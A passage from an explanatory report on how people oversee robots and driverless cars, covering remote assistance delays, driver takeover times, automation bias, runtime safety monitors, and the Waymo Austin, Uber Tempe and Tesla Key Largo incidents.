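| "Bring my usual cup" | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | Fetches red | Asks |
| "Bring the cup" | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | Asks | Asks |

The developer chooses how often the robot may be wrong, and that determines how many questions it asks. A model with poor probabilities still meets the target, but it needs a lower cut-off, so the robot asks more often. This is much better than picking a confidence threshold by feel.

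The guarantee has limits. It is an average over tasks, so the robot could do very well on cups and badly on medicines and still meet its target. It holds only if new tasks resemble the examples, and they may not if the robot moves to another house. It covers the choice of a step but not its execution, so a robot that correctly selects the red cup can still drop it. It also depends on the person answering correctly.

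Later work has looked more closely at what a robot should ask about. AmbiK, a 2025 collection of 2,000 kitchen tasks, pairs each ambiguous instruction with a clear version and sorts the ambiguities into preference, common sense and safety. The distinction is useful because the robot should respond differently to each type. It has to ask which cup is the owner's favourite, but if it also asks whether the milk goes back in the fridge, the owner may stop answering its questions.

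VLAs present another difficulty because they usually output a movement directly, without a short list of options to count. In Ask-to-Clarify, also from 2025, one part of the system asks the user questions until the instruction is clear, and another part then generates the actions. This helps when the instruction is vague, but helps less when the robot understands the instruction and misjudges where the cup is.

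### People outside the system

Police officers, road workers and passers-by have no login, no stop button and no view of what a robot has detected. A driverless taxi receives their instructions through its sensors, like everything else about the street. When an officer raises a hand, the software has to detect a person, recognise an officer, interpret the gesture and give it priority over a green light. The officer can tell whether this has worked only by watching the car.

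On 20 November 2026, Waymo announced two recalls, one of which concerned how its cars respond to police hand signals. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for the signals. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing bus assumes that the order still stands, but software has to store the order and needs a rule for when it expires.

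Waymo completed the software update for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The other recall, for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, had no final remedy by the end of the month. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Both recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. For now, Waymo is avoiding the closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways altogether. People could not get the cars to behave correctly on the spot, so they went back to the earliest entry point and changed the limits.

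A person outside the system may be able to do little to control it, as an incident on 6 November showed. Highway patrol officers near San Francisco were holding back traffic while colleagues cleared debris from the road. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. Their flashing lights had not been enough to hold it, so they controlled it by blocking its way, much as people once herded Brooks's robot through doorways.

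In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that such cases are hard because driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules. People wave each other through junctions and improvise when the traffic lights fail. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The designer has to choose how much evidence of authority the car requires. If it requires too little, a prankster can direct a taxi into a junction, and if it requires too much, the car will ignore an off-duty nurse who is waving traffic away from a crash.

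Sometimes a person can take control of a self-driving car only by getting into it. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in early 2026, the company's remote staff did not clear the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a local police officer got in and moved the car.

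## Can a person intervene in time, and what protects people when nobody can?

Whether a person can prevent a collision depends largely on how much time the machine leaves them. Take a self-driving car travelling through a city at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second squared. Once it starts to brake, it needs this much road to stop:

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m

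It also covers some distance before the brakes come on, and that depends on who has to react. (The reaction times here are round assumptions.)

| Who reacts | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Total distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car's computer | 0.2 s | 3 m | about 22 m |
| An alert driver | 1.5 s | 22.5 m | about 41 m |
| A remote adviser | 0.3 s of network delay and 3 s to answer | 49.5 m | about 68 m |

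Suppose a child steps into the road 30 m ahead. The computer would stop the car about 8 m short of the child. The driver would start braking 7.5 m from the child and hit the child at 11.6 m/s. If the car waited for the remote adviser, it would hit the child at full speed after 2 seconds, 1.3 seconds before the adviser's answer arrived.

The same adviser is fast enough at roadworks, where the car can stop and request advice on which lane is open, with only a delay as a result. A person can therefore intervene in time if the machine detects a problem early or can wait safely for an answer. Otherwise, a safeguard on the machine itself has to protect people.

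### The delays that companies report

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven driverless-vehicle companies how long signals take to travel between their vehicles and their remote staff. These are the one-way figures (a dash means that the office's report gives none):

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
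| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office criticises Waymo because its signals take two-thirds longer to reach staff abroad. This adds 0.2 s to a round trip, in which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 m. The car travels another 45 m during the three seconds the adviser spends looking and thinking. For advice, network delay therefore matters much less than how quickly a person can understand an unfamiliar scene. Waymo says in its letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and that it does not intend these requests to help avoid collisions.

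Delay is a bigger problem in remote driving, because it affects every correction. If the video arrives 0.3 s late, a driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, sees no response for a moment and may steer too far. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 s can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive a car remotely, so its missing delay figure matters most. But Tesla says its software checks the connection quality before accepting any command. At the company's limit of 10 mph, a car also covers only about 1.3 m in 0.3 s.

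A delay can also make good advice wrong. A lane may be empty when the car sends the picture but have a cyclist in it by the time the answer arrives. The companies rely on the car to check again before it moves.

### How long drivers take to take over

At SAE's Level 3, the person in the car has to take over on request. They face no network delay, but they may be watching a film when the request comes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

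The review includes an analysis of 520 cases from earlier research, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 s, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. In another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 s, perhaps because many of those drivers were already watching the road. At 15 metres per second, a driver who needs 2.72 s to take over and then brakes fully will stop in about 60 m.

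Drivers' average response time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Most drivers respond quickly, but a few take far longer, and a warning timed for the average driver leaves the slow ones no time to steer or brake. Researchers have often given distracted drivers 7 s of warning. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers, and recommendations in the studies they compare range from 5 to 15 s.

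One comparison of takeover studies proposes that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer for the manoeuvre itself. The recommended buffer averaged 6 s and the takeover time averaged 2.65 s, for a total of 8.65 s, or 130 m at city speed. A longer warning is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. One study found 7 s too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

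When people have less warning, they react faster but not necessarily better. *PADA-AD Test* reports an experiment with 20 drivers in which cutting the time before a collision from 8 s to 5.5 s made them respond more quickly and forcefully, and made them even more likely to brake first. Hard braking can be the right response to an obstacle, but it is a bad one when a lorry is close behind.

All of this assumes that the car can predict the problem. It can give ten seconds' notice that a motorway section is about to end, because the end is on its map, but it can't give the same notice about the child.

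### What watching does to the watcher

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator has to watch for rare failures, but after about half an hour people find it very hard to keep their attention on something that hardly ever changes. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, usually when the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than normal. By then the operator may have had little practice for months. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

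Her paper was an argument rather than an experiment, but later research supports much of it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers become less aware of their surroundings if they do other things while the car drives. The temptation is greater in a highly automated car because it lets them look away. For cars that the driver still has to supervise, however, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies showing many more glances away from the road and others not.

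People who are paying attention can still rely too much on a machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured both in 1999. Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students missed 41 per cent of the events, while students with no computer missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

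Robots can have the same effect. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot visibly lost its way. When the researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, all 26 people followed the robot, even though it led them away from the marked exit they had come in by. The experiment was small and took place in a university building, where people may have assumed that somebody was looking after them.

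### Does it matter which part of the job a machine does?

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis that most of them had worked on. Each of its 18 studies compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more of the work or does later stages of it. With more automation, people performed better while the machine was working but tended to do worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

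A rank correlation between automation and performance is 1 if more automation always goes with a better result, −1 if it always goes with a worse one and 0 if there is no pattern. Across the studies, it averaged 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to resume the task by hand. The effect was much stronger in the six studies where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90.

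The proposed explanation is plausible. Someone who chooses each action has to keep track of the situation, so they already know most of what they need when the machine fails. If the machine also chooses the actions, they have to learn it during the emergency. But the evidence for a sharp border is weaker than the −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six studies seem to have measured how people coped by hand after a breakdown, so the figure is an average of two. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students.

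One of the experiments appears to have involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm in normal operation and when something went wrong. In the results the meta-analysis used, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of what the arm was doing.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 204 undergraduates worked as air traffic controllers in a simulator. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close and what to do. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same 6 conflicts out of 30.

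People whose software had been acting for them took 12.1 s longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many and raised fewer false alarms. This supports the 2014 finding on speed but not on accuracy. A 12-second delay may not matter in a control room where conflicts develop over minutes, but it would be far too long in a car, though we can't assume drivers would be delayed by the same amount.

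Griffiths and colleagues also asked people every three minutes how they felt. Each point of workload above a person's own average, on a ten-point scale, made that person 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict, and each point of fatigue made them 1.4 times less likely. More trust in the software went with better accuracy, contrary to what automation bias would suggest. An earlier study by the same lead researcher had linked rising trust with slower responses, so the effect of trust is still unclear.

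Professionals may be less vulnerable than students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. With more automation, the operators' awareness of the situation improved, and their handling of failures did not get measurably worse. Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation never failed. The failure was a valve that didn't close, and software that helps people follow procedures might well help with that. They add that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference. These are good objections, and the operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation. The nuclear study therefore leaves the question open, but nobody has yet shown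 that the drawbacks of automation are as large for trained crews as for students.

A designer who needs a person to recover from failures still has good reason to let that person make some of the decisions. The evidence is also relevant to how a robot should ask for approval. When a Motional vehicle sends its staff a proposed plan, the software has already chosen what to do, and a busy employee may simply agree. If the vehicle instead asked where the blocked area ends, the employee would have to look in order to answer.

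Another approach, adaptive automation, gives the machine more to do when the person is overloaded and less when they risk losing track of what is happening. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 on its use in industrial work and found that it reliably reduced operators' workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

Most driverless-vehicle companies avoid Bainbridge's vigilance problem by having their staff answer requests rather than watch for failures. Fatigue is harder to avoid. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, according to Interiano, while May Mobility's staff take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Griffiths and colleagues' results suggest these differences could affect how often people catch a mistake.

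### How many robots one person can serve

Companies want each remote employee to serve many vehicles. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person takes to help it when it needs attention. If a warehouse cart runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can serve 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 carts. The extra 1 is the cart the person is helping.

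In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 cars per person. Waymo says only that a request typically lasts seconds. If each request takes 30 seconds, a car must run without help for at least 21 minutes between requests, so that the same person can help the other 42. If each takes 10 seconds, the minimum is 7 minutes.

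These figures are based on some unrealistic assumptions. One is that all 3,000 cars are on the road at once. If a third of them are charging or parked, the rest can request help more often. The others are that all 70 people answer requests without a pause and that any of them can take any request. These overstate how many requests the staff can handle, because the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police, and Waymo assigns a request only to someone certified for it.

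Another estimate uses mileage, so it doesn't depend on how many cars are on the road. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week. Seventy people answering 30-second requests without a break could handle about 1.4 million requests a week, or roughly one for every 2.8 miles. This is the most Waymo's staff could have handled at that pace, and the actual number of requests could be far lower.

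Requests also don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights in part of a city, and 500 cars ask for help at the same moment. With 70 people and 30 seconds per request, the last cars would get an answer after 4 minutes, and any car that stopped to wait would block the cars behind it. A fleet with enough staff for average demand can therefore run short of people when it most needs them. According to its letter to Markey, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis in service, which is a sensible precaution.

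The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to work out what is happening. An employee who has just helped a car in Phoenix and now sees a junction in San Francisco has to make sense of the new scene from scratch. Later versions include this time and the time robots spend waiting in a queue, and both reduce the number of robots one person can serve.

### Stopping somewhere safe

If nobody answers, a driverless vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and the companies' letters describe several ways to do this. An Aurora truck that receives no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If a Waymo car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A Motional vehicle comes to a controlled stop or stays where it is, and the company may send someone to it. In all these cases, the vehicle has to keep sensing and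 steering for a while, so the fallback depends on much of the same equipment as normal driving.

Markey's office points out another assumption, that the car can reach a safe place without the advice it requested. A car that requests help because it can't interpret the lane markings may not be able to interpret the shoulder either, so the safest place it can reach may be the lane it is already in.

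### A simple controller in reserve

A minimal risk condition protects people when a system detects that something is wrong, but a learned policy may not detect its own failures. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex that doesn't depend on the policy detecting them. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them.

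On every cycle, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the complex controller did the worst thing it can before the next check. If so, the monitor lets the complex controller continue. Otherwise, it switches to the simple one.

Take the car again, with a monitor that checks ten times a second and a simple controller that only brakes. At worst, a learned driving model might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. In that tenth of a second the car would travel 1.5 m and reach 15.3 metres per second, from which it needs 19.5 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the brakes if an obstacle is closer than 21 m. (A real monitor would also allow for the delay in its own sensors and brakes.)

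Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, which is far more practical than verifying a neural network with billions of numbers. Grid Robotics proposed an event monitor based on the same idea for robots run by general-purpose models. The monitor could not hand over to a person instead, because a driver who needs 1.5 s to react would hit an obstacle 21 m away before touching the brake.

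### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function lets a robot carry on with its task and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. The designer writes a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For the warehouse cart, which should stay at least 1 m from people, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus 1:

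h = d − 1

The software then allows only commands u that satisfy this inequality:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

ḣ is how fast h changes under that command, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, the cart may approach the person quickly. As h shrinks, the cart has to approach more slowly, and when h reaches zero it may not come any closer. If the inequality always holds, h never falls faster than exponential decay, which approaches zero without crossing it, so a cart that starts safe stays safe.

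If the person is standing still and the cart drives towards them at speed v, the distance shrinks at v, so ḣ = −v. The inequality becomes:

v ≤ α (d − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second, the cart may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 m away, 1 metre per second at 3 m and 0.5 metres per second at 2 m. A learned policy can output any speed, and the software passes on the closest speed that the inequality allows.

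The cart's brakes limit the designer's choice of α. A cart that follows this speed limit from 2 metres per second has to slow down at α × 2. When α is 0.5, that is 1 metre per second squared, the most its brakes can do. With α = 1, the cart could stay fast for longer, but it would need brakes twice as strong. The guarantee holds in theory for both values, so an engineer has to check that the actual machine can brake as hard as the chosen α requires.

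If the person walks towards the cart at 1 metre per second, the limit becomes v ≤ 0.5 (d − 1) − 1. The cart then has to stop when the person is 3 m away and reverse if they come closer. If a shelf behind the cart prevents it from reversing, no possible command satisfies the inequality, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### How far a robot should stay from a worker

Factories have long kept people and robot arms apart with fences. *ISO/TS 15066*, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016, sets out how they can share a space. One method is to keep the arm far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added the specification's requirements.

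In slightly simplified form, the minimum distance is:

S = vₕ (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ Tᵣ + B + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards them. Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is how far the robot moves while stopping. C is how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification assumes they are walking briskly straight towards the robot, at 1.6 metres per second.

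Say an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 1 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Undetected reach | assumed | 0.85 m |
| Measurement errors | assumed | 0.12 m |
| Minimum distance | | **1.86 m** |

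The arm must start to stop if anyone comes closer than 1.86 m. If it slows to a quarter of its speed and brakes just as hard, it needs only 1.28 m, so it can keep working with people nearby. Most of that distance allows for how far someone could reach towards the arm before the sensor detects them, and a better sensor would reduce it.

The same formula shows that braking at 3 m is too late for the warehouse cart if a person is walking towards it. The 3 m rule left a margin of 0.6 m because the person stood still. The cart takes up to 0.2 s to react and 2 s to stop. In that time it travels 2.4 m and the person walks 3.5 m, so it should start to brake at almost 6 m, without any allowance for reach or measurement errors.

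A robot cannot keep a fixed distance from somebody it is helping out of bed. For tasks that involve contact, the specification instead limits the force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body.

### Where the built-in judgements fail

All these protections apply choices that people made earlier. Somebody decided that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, that 1 m is close enough for a cart, and that a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It is much better to make these choices calmly, with test data and colleagues to argue with, than in a second and a half, but the people who made them could not see the situation in which the robot would apply them.

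A worker who runs towards the arm at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 m while the arm reacts and stops, rather than 0.64 m, so the arm should start to stop when the worker is about half a metre farther away. On a wet road, the car may brake at only 3 metres per second squared. If its monitor still uses the figure for a dry road and switches to the brakes 21 m from an obstacle, the car hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second, even though the simple controller works exactly as its engineers verified it for a dry road.

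The protections also depend on the sense stage. If the cart overestimates the distance to a person by 0.5 m, its barrier function keeps it 0.5 m from them instead of 1 m. If it doesn't detect the person at all, h stays large and the software passes on every command unchanged. A second sensor of a different type helps, because pallet wrap that disrupts a laser scanner may not affect a radar. Running the same camera images through a second program helps much less.

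Most of these methods also work only if a stationary machine is safe. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway needs 120 m to stop, 45 m to react and 75 m to brake, so a car that stops just beyond a bend with 100 m of visibility creates a new danger. A car on a railway crossing or next to a burning building should keep moving. If a surgical robot freezes with an instrument inside a patient, someone may need to withdraw the instrument by hand.

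Humanoids are harder still to stop safely, because an emergency stop that cuts the power could drop one onto the person it was meant to protect. A humanoid therefore needs something like a minimal risk condition of its own, such as crouching or sitting down, and a designer has to work out what it should do if it is halfway up a flight of stairs carrying hot drinks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers are working on falls and hardware failures, but that safety standards lag behind the technology.

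In some of these cases, a person has time to help again once the car has stopped. A car stopped in a live lane can stay there for minutes, and a remote employee who can see the traffic may be able to move it. Tesla's low-speed remote driving and Waymo's tool for moving a car onto the shoulder exist for such cases. Neither helps the first driver who comes round a bend and meets the stopped car, so the car's software still has to choose a better place to stop before a remote employee responds.

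## Where did responsibility fall when robots caused or risked harm?

A remote adviser can give a wrong answer even with plenty of time, as one did in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Nobody was harmed, but people died in three of the four older cases below, and a person was seriously injured in the fourth. The cases range from one in which a person answered a single question to one in which nobody was supervising a car when it made its worst mistake.

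### A wrong answer about a school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. Texas law requires traffic to stop for these signals and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the other direction.

According to preliminary facts from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind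 it did the same. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

The car had therefore sensed enough to stop, and a person then gave it the information that started it moving again. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely, because Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines, not Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when the car is standing still and the stop arms stay out. The NTSB has not yet published what the agent could see, which would help to show whether the agent was careless or had a poor view.

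Waymo had already fixed a different fault with the same result. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. According to the report, Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then wrongly concluded they were in the bus's way and drove on to clear it. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the agent's "No".

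### Do the cars reject bad advice?

All seven driverless-vehicle companies had told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this. But the companies' promises differed. Zoox wrote in its letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its cars can reject suggestions and are designed to refuse unsafe *path* suggestions.

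The agent in Austin settled the one point the car was uncertain about rather than suggesting a path, so the car had little to check the answer against. Waymo's recall filing says its cars could detect and avoid people while passing a school bus. The car may therefore have been ready to brake for a child in its path while breaking the law that protects children who haven't yet stepped into the road.

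Waymo could defend its narrower claim on these grounds, but I don't think the defence is strong. The stop arms were extended, so the answer was wrong, and the car acted on it.

A car can do better by treating the answer as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and agents give the wrong answer one time in twenty. (Both figures are invented.) After a "No", Bayes' rule gives the chance that they are active as:

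(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32 per cent

A car that did this calculation would stay where it was, or ask a second agent. Even if its own estimate started at 50 per cent, a 5 per cent chance would remain, which seems too high when children are boarding and the alternative is to wait a minute. A car that replaced its own estimate with the agent's answer would put the chance at zero. Designers can also let one person's "Yes" keep a car stopped without letting one person's "No" release it.

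Another dispute is whether the agent was driving. Koopman argues that telling a car the colour of a traffic light is part of driving it, and that Waymo's cars arguably drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while they ask for help. On that view, the agent was briefly driving when the car passed a school bus. The NTSB describes the exchange as remote assistance, which fits what the agent did, but answering "No" had as much effect on the car as releasing a brake pedal.

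### The Austin investigations so far

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In January 2026, a spokesperson expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*. The agency has since added a 25 March incident to the investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports. It was still investigating in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

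NHTSA opened a separate inquiry that month into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That suggests an improvement, although violations that nobody recorded would not have led to citations.

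The consequences for Waymo have been light so far. The district issued $300 tickets, so tickets for all 19 violations would total $5,700. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. He could find no state penalty for Waymo, though he says a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. Comparing Waymo to a single driver is a little unfair because the violations are spread over a fleet, but cars running the same software also repeat the same mistake.

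Waymo wrote in its letter that it immediately decertifies staff who make mistakes and retrains them before they return. The NTSB's preliminary facts don't mention whether Waymo did this with the agent. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

### Monitoring a test car: Tempe, 2018

An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

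The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | A vehicle | Continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | "Other" | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between vehicle and "other" | Continued |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle | Continued |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
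| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back its braking for a second |
| 0.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The car first detected her from roughly 110 m away. At 44 mph, it needed about 28 m to stop under the hardest braking its software allowed, 7 metres per second squared. It had ample room to stop, but it did not predict that she would walk into its lane. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept treating her as an object that was standing still or moving along the road. As Smart Cities Dive notes, Uber's designers also had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

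By the time the software recognised the emergency, it could no longer prevent the collision, but it could have made it less severe. Each second of full braking would have cut the car's speed by about 16 mph. Uber's developers had instead programmed a one-second pause, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the software slowed the car only gently and sounded an alarm.

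Vasquez had 0.2 seconds between the alarm and the impact. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The Volvo that Uber converted came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off while Uber's software was driving, explaining that the two systems were incompatible (Streetsblog USA). Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

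Vasquez could still have prevented the crash. She was looking down until about a second before the impact. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a phone. Her lawyers later said the video was just playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators blamed her use of her personal phone and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

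But Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to catch. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, as well as Herzberg's own crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight.

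In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case over from Maricopa County because of a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Nobody who designed the one-second pause or removed the second operator faced charges either. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

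### Driving with assistance: Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he had to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph, went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

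McGee had more control than Vasquez had, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed and kept it from braking. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee accepted blame in court, but also testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

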